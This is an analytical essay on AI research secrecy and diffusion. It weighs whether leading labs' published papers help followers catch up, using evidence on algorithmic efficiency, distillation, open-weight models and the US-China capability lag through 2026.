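The other scale-dependent advance that Gundlach and colleagues identified is Chinchilla, the finding that DeepMind had hesitated to publish. The advice in influential research from 2020 was to spend most of any extra compute on making models larger. Chinchilla showed that developers should increase the amount of training text as quickly as model size. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, a developer who followed the old advice with a budget of 10²⁰ calculations wasted only about a fifth of them, but one with a budget of 10²⁴ used about 18 times as much compute as necessary. If the formula is right, DeepMind's paper most helped developers who were already planning very large training runs.

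Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² calculations, which they took as the typical training budget of a notable model in 2023. At that budget, all the advances they counted together made training 3,360 times as compute-efficient as it was with the LSTM alone. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, Chinchilla 3.7 and everything else 2.6. Because these gains multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms, and by that measure the transformer and Chinchilla account for 88% of the total. They conclude that developers with more compute have benefited more from better algorithms than developers with less.

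Their largest transformer, however, had only 29 million weights, while DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho criticised an earlier version of the paper for "heroically extrapolating" its results to budgets about 100,000 times larger than those it had tested. Extrapolating that far makes small errors matter a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25%, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, even with the curve fixed to their small-scale measurements. The two scale-dependent advances accounted for most of the gain throughout that range. A better-tuned LSTM could still reduce the difference, and the assumption that developers followed the 2020 advice is uncertain for many models.

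Mixture of experts, the borrowed design that probably saves DeepSeek the most computation, may also be scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a flat twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later estimates, sevenfold at 10²² calculations and twentyfold at 10²⁰. The estimates differ in size, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

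Nobody has made a comparable measurement for reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the recent gains in reasoning. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works better at larger scales. A model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and a very small model may solve almost none.

Better data may have the opposite effect, helping small models more than large ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and training datasets published between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ calculations, progress in datasets was worth a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for designs. They think careful selection of text may matter less for larger models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. Forethought also cites a study in which filtering the data helped when compute was scarce but did harm when there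 was enough of it.

If that is right, followers with little compute may gain more than leaders from published work on data. But papers often leave out their data, so these gains would probably come mainly from public datasets such as those Patel and Han tested.

### What do released models show?

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models that companies and researchers released from October 2022 to March 2025. Using estimates of the models' training compute, it divided the differences in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, among four causes: compute, progress shared by the whole field, advantages specific to a company, and anything specific to one model.

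They expressed progress as an equivalent increase in compute. They measured performance in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. Models released in the last third of the period had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first third with the same compute and developer. Shared progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

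Over the same period, the training compute of the best model grew almost 5,000-fold, which is why Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between Llama 2, the best model in the first third of the period, and GPT-4.5, the best in the last third. Greater compute alone would have raised them by 2.9, and shared progress would have added 0.7, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model of its size, which offset part of the gain.

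Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15%, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold, with shared progress and companies' own techniques contributing about equally. When smaller developers are included, the compute needed fell about 8,000-fold. A follower could therefore reach this level with far less compute by 2025, although the leaders were far above it by then.

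The 50-fold figure probably overstates the fall in compute needed for the task. Nvidia made the later model in the comparison, Minitron 4B, by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller one to imitate it. The estimate counts only the compute used on the small model, but a developer starting from nothing would also have to train the large one.

The estimates at the high end of the range have problems too. Mertens and colleagues took compute figures for many proprietary models from one website, which estimated about 4 × 10²⁷ calculations for GPT-4.5. That looks too high, because under Epoch AI's largest assumptions about the run, 100,000 chips for 165 days, the chips could have done only about 1.4 × 10²⁷ calculations at full speed in the usual number format. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. With a tenth of the estimated compute, the increase since Llama 2 would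 still predict a rise of 2.1 in the log-odds. Mertens and colleagues also got similar results when they left out all the models with figures from that website.

A more important limitation is that they excluded ten reasoning models because they didn't know how much compute those models used while answering. When they added these models, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Reasoning models have since become standard, so compute's share could now be lower.

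The study also can't settle whether large developers gain more from shared advances, because its main calculation assumes that every model released in a given period gains equally. Separate calculations for major developers, using the same conversion, put shared progress at a factor of about 51 for their larger models and only 1.7 for their smaller ones. That difference would fit advances that help larger models more, but each group has just 61 models, and the result for the smaller ones is too uncertain to distinguish from no progress.

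"Shared progress" also includes more than publication. It covers anything that made the whole field more efficient during the period, including open weights, better public data, people changing jobs, and methods that several companies discovered independently. The factor of 7.5 is therefore a high estimate of the efficiency models gained from papers published during the period. It excludes gains from older papers, such as the one on the transformer, which developers were already using in 2022.

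### Does copying help laboratories with less compute?

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho argues that copying can make up for a large difference in compute only if it helps laboratories with little compute much more than those with a lot. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If both sides benefit equally from copying, Ho writes, "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap".

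Ho doubts that copying favors followers enough for them to catch up. Large laboratories also read the academic literature and can copy their smaller rivals, especially when those rivals release their models. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but many leave universities, which have little compute, for the largest companies. Ho makes a partial exception for distillation, which he guesses could cut the compute a follower needs severalfold. That would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it.

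Ho asks whether copying could make up for a tenfold difference in compute, which is a demanding test. The subsidy argument requires only that copying shrink the leader's advantage. If copying were worth twice as much to followers as to leaders, it would turn a tenfold gap in effective compute into a fivefold one. Ho would be right that followers couldn't fully compete, but openness would still have halved the leader's advantage, which would support the subsidy argument. He describes his evidence as limited and doesn't rule out that a large breakthrough could help followers more.

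### When is a fixed level of performance enough?

A follower doesn't always need to match the leader. A company that wants to sort customer complaints needs a model that does it reliably, and has little use for one that can also prove theorems. An army that wants to identify vehicles in satellite images may be in the same position. The access effect matters most for such purposes, and followers gain more than the leader because the leader could already do the job.

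How long a follower must wait to match the leader's present capability depends on how quickly the compute needed for that capability falls. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A follower that has a tenth of the leader's compute and never gets more would reach the leader's present level in about 25 months at the lowest rate and about 7 months at the highest.

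*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimate. Scher tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of a series of scores on an index of AI capabilities. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average using his own weights was 57-fold. Results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, so neither number is precise. In the comments, a critic objected that developers increasingly tune their models to such tests, and that reasoning models use less compute in training but more when they answer. The critic still agreed that threefold was too low.

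Papers explain only part of this decline. Scher notes that followers can also train on data generated by stronger models and benefit from knowing a capability is possible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, worked out when smaller developers eventually converge on the frontier. In their model, everyone benefits from better chips and algorithms, but only the leader keeps increasing its spending. If P is performance, C₀ is the compute both sides start with, and effective compute grows by a factor of b each year for the leader and a for the follower, the gap after t years is

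P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀), with b > a > 1.

They call a measure of performance "meek" if this gap always shrinks to zero eventually, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both sides approach the same limit. Most measures without an upper limit are mighty, and the exceptions are those that grow extremely slowly with compute.

One example uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Fogelson and colleagues assume that this length doubles every seven months at the frontier. They also assume chips become 1.36 times as efficient each year and algorithms 2.8 times, while the leader triples its spending. Under these assumptions, the follower advances about 55% as fast as the leader. The table applies their formulas, starting from GPT-4's release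 in March 2023.

| Years after start | Success on one-hour tasks, leader | Success on one-hour tasks, follower | Task length at 50% success, leader | Task length at 50% success, follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 2 | 51% | 29% | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes |
| 4 | 89% | 56% | 11 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 8 | 99.8% | 92% | 1,300 hours | 18 hours |

On one-hour tasks, the gap between leader and follower grows to 33 percentage points and then shrinks to 7. Measured by task length, the gap keeps growing. Both comparisons use the same models, so it could be right to say that the follower is catching up and also that it is falling behind. These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, and real followers also increase their spending.

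The same formulas show how much a follower with a fixed goal depends on shared progress. If the follower received only half of the algorithmic progress (in logarithms) and the leader kept its speed, the follower's success rate on one-hour tasks after eight years would be 68% rather than 92%. If it received none and benefited only from better chips, the rate would be 28%. Secrecy could therefore delay a follower for years, even on a measure where it would eventually catch up. But withholding papers alone would have a smaller effect than this, because the calculation cuts algorithmic progress from every source, including the follower's own discoveries.

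Fogelson and colleagues similarly conclude that when a rival needs only a fixed level of capability, export controls on chips delay it but don't stop it permanently. This matters most for dangerous capabilities, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, because much of the harm becomes possible once a model is good enough, no matter how much better the leader's model is.

Many military uses don't have a fixed goal, however, because the opponent improves too. Any budget smartphone can now run a chess program that beats the world champion, but that program would still lose to a stronger one on a larger computer. Likewise, a model that can find weaknesses in today's software may be of little use against a defender who has already used a better model to find and repair them. A follower attacking such a defender gains from a published advance only if it helps the follower more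 than the defender.

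## Would followers have caught up without the papers?

Withholding a paper protects a lead only if followers can't get the method some other way. Two well-known cases suggest how far followers can get when the leader has published little.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind showed its results in late 2020 at CASP14, a contest for such predictions, but published the full method only on 15 July 2021. A small academic team published its own version, RoseTTAFold, on the same day. According to Epoch AI, the team had known only the outline of DeepMind's method, which was that AlphaFold 2 compared the protein with related ones, used attention, and produced the shape with a single network trained end to end. The team hadn't known the exact architecture, the training techniques or the formulas that measured the network's errors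 during training.

RoseTTAFold scored about 80 out of 100 for how closely its predicted shapes matched the real ones, and AlphaFold 2 scored about 90, so RoseTTAFold fell twice as far short of a perfect match. It used half as much compute, by a rough estimate, which could explain part of the difference. The team got this close with a few hints and about seven months, but matching AlphaFold 2 probably depended on details it didn't have. Nobody knows how well it would have done without the hints.

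The other case is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI released early versions in September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning, but didn't publish the method and hid the model's full reasoning from customers. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, a little over four months later, and Anthropic and xAI released theirs in February 2025. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, R1 scored 139, between the smaller of OpenAI's September models (137) and the full o1 from December (143). Epoch AI also estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

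DeepSeek probably needed more than four months to catch up, because OpenAI must have finished the early versions some time before announcing them. DeepSeek also had a head start. It had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1, seven months before o1 appeared, so it may already have been working towards a reasoning model. Epoch AI's Anson Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the idea within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that's true, Anthropic had probably done related work too.

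For comparison, the Tsinghua and ByteDance team had DeepSeek's report on R1 and needed about two months to match its result on a small model. The tasks differ and there are only three cases, but they suggest that a paper saves a capable follower a few months. The followers also succeeded in all three cases, and teams that failed to copy an unpublished method would mostly have kept quiet about it.

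### What does a finished product reveal?

After Roger Bannister ran a mile in under four minutes in 1954, other runners soon did the same. Ho thinks AI has "four minute mile" effects too. Once one laboratory makes a breakthrough, the others know it's possible and put much more effort into it.

A simple example shows why this knowledge is valuable. Suppose a laboratory has ten possible approaches to a problem and believes there's a 50% chance that exactly one of them works, and otherwise none does. It tries eight, and all of them fail. By Bayes' rule, the chance that one of the last two works is now

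(0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 1/6,

so the ninth attempt has only a one in twelve chance of success. Many managers would give up at this point. But if a rival is already selling a product that works, and must have used one of the ten approaches, the ninth attempt has a 50% chance.

The product gives the laboratory a reason to keep looking but doesn't show which of the ten approaches works. A paper would identify it at the start, saving the laboratory 4.5 of the 5.5 attempts it would otherwise need on average. That saving is worth a lot more if each attempt takes a large training run than if it takes only a test on a small model, in which case the product alone may be enough.

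Anyone who tried o1 on a hard mathematics problem could tell that OpenAI had found something new. A leader can hide this kind of success only by keeping the product to itself and giving up the income from it. Secrecy should better protect advances that leave little trace in a product. For example, a method that halves the cost of training leaves the finished model looking much the same, so rivals may not realise that there is anything to find.

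### Which other routes carry the knowledge?

Researchers who change employers take with them much of what papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often live in the same area and can easily change jobs, so the laboratory staff who told Albergotti that the research might as well be published may be nearly right about those three companies.

Fewer people seem to carry such knowledge to China. Epoch AI reports that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Higher pay is one likely reason. A junior research scientist earns roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Staff moves therefore probably substitute well for papers among American companies, but less well between the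 United States and China. A single well-informed researcher could still make a large difference, and nobody has measured how much knowledge researchers take with them when they move.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is a more important way for AI capabilities to reach China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly bought it from resellers who ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic blocked. Tom's Hardware reports a later accusation against Alibaba about activity from April to June 2026.

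Ho assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange when he estimates how much data MiniMax could have collected. The table applies this assumption to all four companies.

| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 billion |

DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models. By that standard, MiniMax and Alibaba could have collected far more than they needed for a strong effect, while DeepSeek's share looks small. But token counts don't fully measure the benefit, because Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers, and such grades can guide reinforcement learning without much text. The figures also include only the activity Anthropic detected on its own models.

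Distillation can work very quickly. In November 2024, two months after the first versions of o1 appeared, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had selected about 5,000 of its answers, translated them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, cites this as an early case of a practice that has since become common in Chinese industry. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

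A copy is usually weaker than the original, particularly if it's much smaller. R1 scored 80% on a set of competition mathematics problems. After training on R1's answers, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 73% and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. Ho also thinks distillation can't supply all of a model's reasoning ability, because a model that has to work in many different settings usually needs a lot of reinforcement learning of its own.

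People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. In September 2026, US authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. One American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says that the accused laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extracted. All these parties have an interest in the answer. Anthropic, for example, supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are.

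The best evidence that distillation matters comes from efforts to stop it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter said that American companies' improved safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If so, Z.ai relied on distillation enough that restricting it helped delay the model. Z.ai could still make progress, though. That same month it released GLM-5.4, an improved version of an existing model, which the company says can match models about three times as large.

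Distillation is therefore probably one major reason why Chinese models are so close to American ones. Ho guesses that it reduces the compute a follower needs severalfold. That would be in the same range as the 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues attributed to all shared progress between 2022 and 2025, though the comparison is loose because the two figures measure different things. Distillation replaces only part of what a paper provides, since it supplies training data but doesn't reveal the leader's architecture or methods.

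Theft of code or model weights could give a follower everything a paper omits, but too little is public to estimate how much it has helped followers catch up.

### Has the gap grown since leaders became secretive?

The leading American laboratories began to withhold their most important methods around 2023, which created a rough natural experiment. If followers had been keeping up mainly by reading these laboratories' papers, the gap should have grown since then.

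Up to the middle of 2026, the lag between the best American and Chinese models hadn't grown in any consistent way. According to Epoch AI, it has varied between four and 14 months since 2023. At the end of 2025, several Chinese models scored about 145 on Epoch's index, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed in April, so the lag was roughly eight months. In spring 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind.

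Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model yet. It entered Artificial Analysis's ranking in third place, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both less than six weeks old. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it also beat those two models in a test of web page design. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

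K3's lag depended on the test. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated it from the release dates of the American models that scored just above and just below K3.

| Date | Chinese model | Lag | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Several | About 8 months | Epoch AI's index |
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months | CAISI's tests |
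| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Epoch AI's index, preliminary score |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | Artificial Analysis's index |

More than half of Artificial Analysis's index consists of short programming problems and tasks for AI agents, which K3 does well. Epoch AI's index gives more credit for harder tests, and K3 did poorly on one of these, a set of advanced mathematics problems. It did even worse at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control of the program in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

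The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain such uneven results. A distilled model learns mainly the skills that its developer asked the stronger model to demonstrate. According to Anthropic, Moonshot had collected Claude's answers on programming, data analysis and the use of software tools. K3 is strong in programming, but a laboratory that chose to train its model on those skills without distillation would get a similar pattern.

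The gap appears to have narrowed more steadily when measured in percentages. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Bloomberg Intelligence, which uses a different ranking, found a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Part of this decline may come from scores approaching a ceiling.

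All these comparisons use release dates, which can make the leader's advantage look smaller than it is. Anthropic's staff had access to the model Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 estimates that Chinese models won't match it until about the end of the year at the earliest. Since July, American companies have released stronger models, and by December no Chinese model was in Artificial Analysis's top ten. The gap may be widening, but a few months of data are too little to distinguish a new trend from the usual swings between releases.

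In the simplified version of Gan's model, a six-month gap at the start of 2023 would have grown to 11 months by July 2026 if secrecy had then halved the diffusion rate and nothing else had changed. That is well above the measured lag for 2026. If papers accounted for only a fifth of diffusion, losing them would have widened the gap to about 7.4 months, a change too small to detect in a lag that varies between four and 14 months. So if nothing else had changed, the record would count against the idea that leaders' papers supplied half of what followers learned, but not against a smaller contribution.

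### What else changed after 2023?

Distillation grew from academic experiments into an industry. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, and DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories released weights and detailed reports. These new sources may have replaced the papers that leaders stopped publishing. In Gan's model, if secrecy had lowered the diffusion rate from 0.1 to 0.06, the gap would eventually have grown from 6 months to 10. If distillation and open weights had then added 0.04 to the rate, the gap would have returned to 6 months, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the missing papers hadn't mattered.

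Followers can also study open-weight models that are close to the frontier, even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish nothing. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones.

Access to compute changed at about the same time as publication did. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. If the gap had grown after 2023, it would have been hard to tell whether missing chips or missing papers were the cause. Chan thinks Chinese laboratories stayed close despite the controls by using more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented in other countries, and distillation. Any of these could have hidden the effect of secrecy.

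Moonshot's dependence on rented chips suggests how much compute matters. The company usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with its plans told Reuters that it expects to take 12 months or more per release if it loses all access to overseas computing power, The Business Times reports. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for the large overseas data centres that Chinese companies use.

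If Moonshot released a model every 12 months instead of every six, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Moonshot's average lag would therefore grow by three months, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. With less compute, new models would probably also be further behind at release.

This is a forecast from unnamed people about a complete loss of access that hasn't happened. It also can't be compared fairly with the loss of papers, because Moonshot knows how many chips it rents and can work out what it would do without them, but it can't know what an unpublished paper would have saved it. So companies will tend to report shortages of compute more often than shortages of knowledge, whichever hurts them more.

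### Did secrecy come too late to matter?

Someone who sees publication as a subsidy can accept all this evidence and reply that the leaders had already published the most valuable research. By 2023, anyone could read about the transformer, mixture of experts, PPO and Chinchilla. The gap since then is evidence only about the value of the papers that leaders would have published later.

Secrecy might have worked better for the transformer than it did for o1. In 2017 the transformer's main visible result was better translation. Users of Google's translation service could have noticed the improvement, but they couldn't have worked out that a new architecture was responsible. Much of the transformer's advantage also appears only with a lot of compute, so rivals might not have recognised its importance from small experiments.

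Other researchers already had some of the parts of the transformer. A team at the University of Montreal had used attention for translation in 2014, and residual connections dated from 2015. Someone would probably have combined them in a similar way before long, but the delay could have been one year or several. Without the transformer paper, OpenAI might not have had GPT-4 by 2023, and Chinese companies might have had no such model to try to match.

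The reply is less useful as advice to a leader today, since nobody can withdraw the old papers. A leader now needs to consider whether the next advance will be more like the transformer or more like o1. Reasoning models are the largest advance since leaders became secretive. Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since they appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI kept its method secret, which protected its lead for only a few months. But o1's abilities were obvious to every customer, and DeepSeek had already published a suitable training method. A leader that discovered a cheaper way to train models, with no visible effect on its products, could probably keep the advantage for longer if the people who knew about it didn't leave for a rival.

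## What does the leader learn from followers?

DeepSeek published the training method behind its reasoning model, while OpenAI kept its method secret. This contradicts the third step of the subsidy argument, which is that followers read more than they contribute. That was a fair description of Chinese companies in 2023, when many of them were building on Llama. Since then, the leading American laboratories have published fewer of their methods, and several Chinese ones have regularly released detailed reports and open weights.

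In *Open Language Models* (2026), a lecture at Harvard, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert listed the key open-weight models since 2023. All four from 2023 came from Meta or the French company Mistral. In 2024 Meta and DeepSeek had two each. Five of the six from 2025 were Chinese, and so were all four from February to August 2026. The search company Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face's site in 2024 to over 100 in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026).

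The United States as a whole still has more open models than China. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, counts 622 American open models and 337 Chinese ones by 2025, up from 213 and 32 in 2022. But the best American models are closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the top four models in Artificial Analysis's ranking on 1 September were closed and the next four were open.

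Some Chinese developers release a lot about their models. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, a technical report and key parts of the software infrastructure it used for training, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), an article from China's state news agency, Xinhua. Releases still usually leave out data. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases from various developers, and none included the full recipe for its training data.

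### Chinese methods in American research

The Chinese method that Americans have most clearly taken up is probably GRPO, DeepSeek's form of reinforcement learning. Tiezhen Wang, who led Hugging Face's work with Asian developers until May 2026, told the magazine Rest of World that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm was becoming "the default setting for many U.S. research labs" (Lo, *Can open-source beat OpenAI?*, 2026). He did not name the labs, and he may have meant university groups rather than OpenAI or Anthropic. His job had been to help Asian companies launch open models, so he had some reason to emphasise their influence.

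It is easier to confirm that researchers outside the big companies have used DeepSeek's methods. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that other laboratories had tried to replicate R1 and that researchers were applying its methods in their own work. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face said the replications suggested that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough to work without copying OpenAI's outputs.

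Luong claims more broadly that Chinese laboratories have developed advances that are "now industry standards". But the paper's examples are mixture of experts and step-by-step reasoning, which Google and OpenAI had used before DeepSeek did. Luong acknowledges that DeepSeek popularised mixture of experts in large open models rather than inventing it. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who testified to the House of Representatives, credited DeepSeek's release with prompting American companies to explore more efficient methods. If a leader has neglected an old idea, a follower's success with it is a good reason for the leader to try it again.

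In January 2026 WIRED published an analysis of more than 5,000 papers from the NeurIPS conference. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reports that it found Meta's Llama to be a key element in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and Alibaba's Qwen in more than 60 from American authors. Researchers in each country were therefore using the other's models. These are raw counts, so the comparison between countries would change if one had written many more of the papers. They also measure only the use of open weights, and a researcher can download Qwen and experiment on it without learning anything from Alibaba's publications.

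Company researchers use the other country's models too. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, searched for the names of models in papers and American patents. Researchers at American companies mentioned Chinese models in their papers, though somewhat less often than American ones. Chinese models hardly appeared in the patents.

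Jin and colleagues think that companies avoid naming Chinese models in legal documents, so patents understate how much American industry uses them. Company lawyers and customers may also be keeping the models out of commercial products. Timing may be part of the explanation, because the patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing. An application that mentioned R1, released in January 2025, would usually not have appeared by the time of the study in June 2026. But Qwen has been available since 2023, so the delay can't explain everything.

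### American products built on Chinese models

The best-documented commercial case is Cursor, an American company that makes a programming assistant. In March 2026 it launched its Composer 2 model, and users soon spotted references to Moonshot's Kimi. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" and that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership (full statement quoted in Willison, 2026).

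Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that it was "a miss" not to mention Kimi at the launch, Dataconomy reports. The episode resembles 01.AI's trouble over Llama in 2023, except that this time an American company borrowed from a Chinese one. In both cases the public learned about the borrowing because outsiders noticed it, so other cases may well have gone unnoticed.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that the base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. That share probably understates how much compute Cursor saved, because it leaves out Moonshot's experiments. OpenAI's and MiniMax's accounts imply that exploration uses roughly three to nine times as much compute as the final runs. If that held for Moonshot, its experiments for Kimi K2.5 used at least as much compute as all of Cursor's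 training.

Cursor also gave something back. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, it described its recipe for Composer 2 in a paper, which anyone can read, including Moonshot, and then followed the same recipe for Composer 2.5. Cursor trained Kimi further on a large collection of code, then used reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its own programming tool, rewarding short and elegant answers as well as correct ones.

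Larger companies also use Chinese models. Luong reports that Airbnb uses Qwen in customer service because it's cheap and about as capable as leading American models. The paper also cites an estimate that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models, but this is a rough guess by one partner at a venture capital firm.

Neither Cursor nor Airbnb is a leader in the race to build the best model. Cursor competes with OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming tools, so Moonshot's open weights helped an American company challenge the American leaders. If the leader is the United States, it did get something back from openness in these cases, but OpenAI and Anthropic may only lose customers.

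### How much could a leader gain?

A leader that reads a follower's paper can immediately use the method with more compute than the follower has. Suppose a leader starts the year with ten times a follower's compute. During the year, the leader makes three advances and the follower makes two different ones. Each of the five advances multiplies its user's effective compute by 1.5. The table shows the leader's advantage at the end of the year if knowledge spreads only through publication.

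| Who publishes | Advances the leader can use | Advances the follower can use | Leader's advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 5 | 10-fold |
| Only the leader | 3 | 5 | 4.4-fold |
| Neither | 3 | 2 | 15-fold |
| Only the follower | 5 | 2 | 34-fold |

When Hassabis complained about people who read but don't contribute, he was describing a world in which only the leader publishes. The situation is now closer to the reverse, at least for papers, with DeepSeek publishing more than the leading American laboratories. DeepSeek has still stayed within months of the frontier, presumably because it also learns in ways other than reading papers or makes some of the same discoveries itself.

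The 34-fold figure also assumes that everything the follower finds is new to the leader. Lambert (2026) points out in *How open model ecosystems compound* that closed laboratories can read open companies' reports but tend to gain less from them because they are already some months ahead. GRPO may be an example, because OpenAI already had PPO and may have been working on o1 when DeepSeek published GRPO in early 2024. Latent attention could have been more useful to a leader, because DeepSeek developed it to save memory, and an American laboratory with plenty of chips had less need to look for such a method. If the gain from a borrowed method grows with compute, the leader also gains more from it than the follower that invented it.

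Outsiders can't check which of these methods the leading laboratories use. A customer couldn't tell from Claude's answers, for example, whether Anthropic uses latent attention. So the known cases are a minimum. The full benefit to leaders could be much larger, but the known cases aren't evidence that it is.

### Why would a follower publish?

In the table, the follower ends up further behind if it publishes, whatever the leader does. Chinese laboratories must therefore expect some other benefit from publishing.

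One reason followers publish their methods is that they have less to lose. A leader can charge a high price for an ability that no other company offers, and publishing the method would put that income at risk. A follower's customers can already buy a better model elsewhere, so the follower earns less from secrecy.

A less famous company also needs attention more. Wang told Lo that a new laboratory struggles to hire top researchers until it has publicly released good work. It can still make money from a free model, since running one takes engineering and many users would rather pay the developer to do it. OpenAI and Anthropic already have famous products, so a widely read paper would add less to their reputations.

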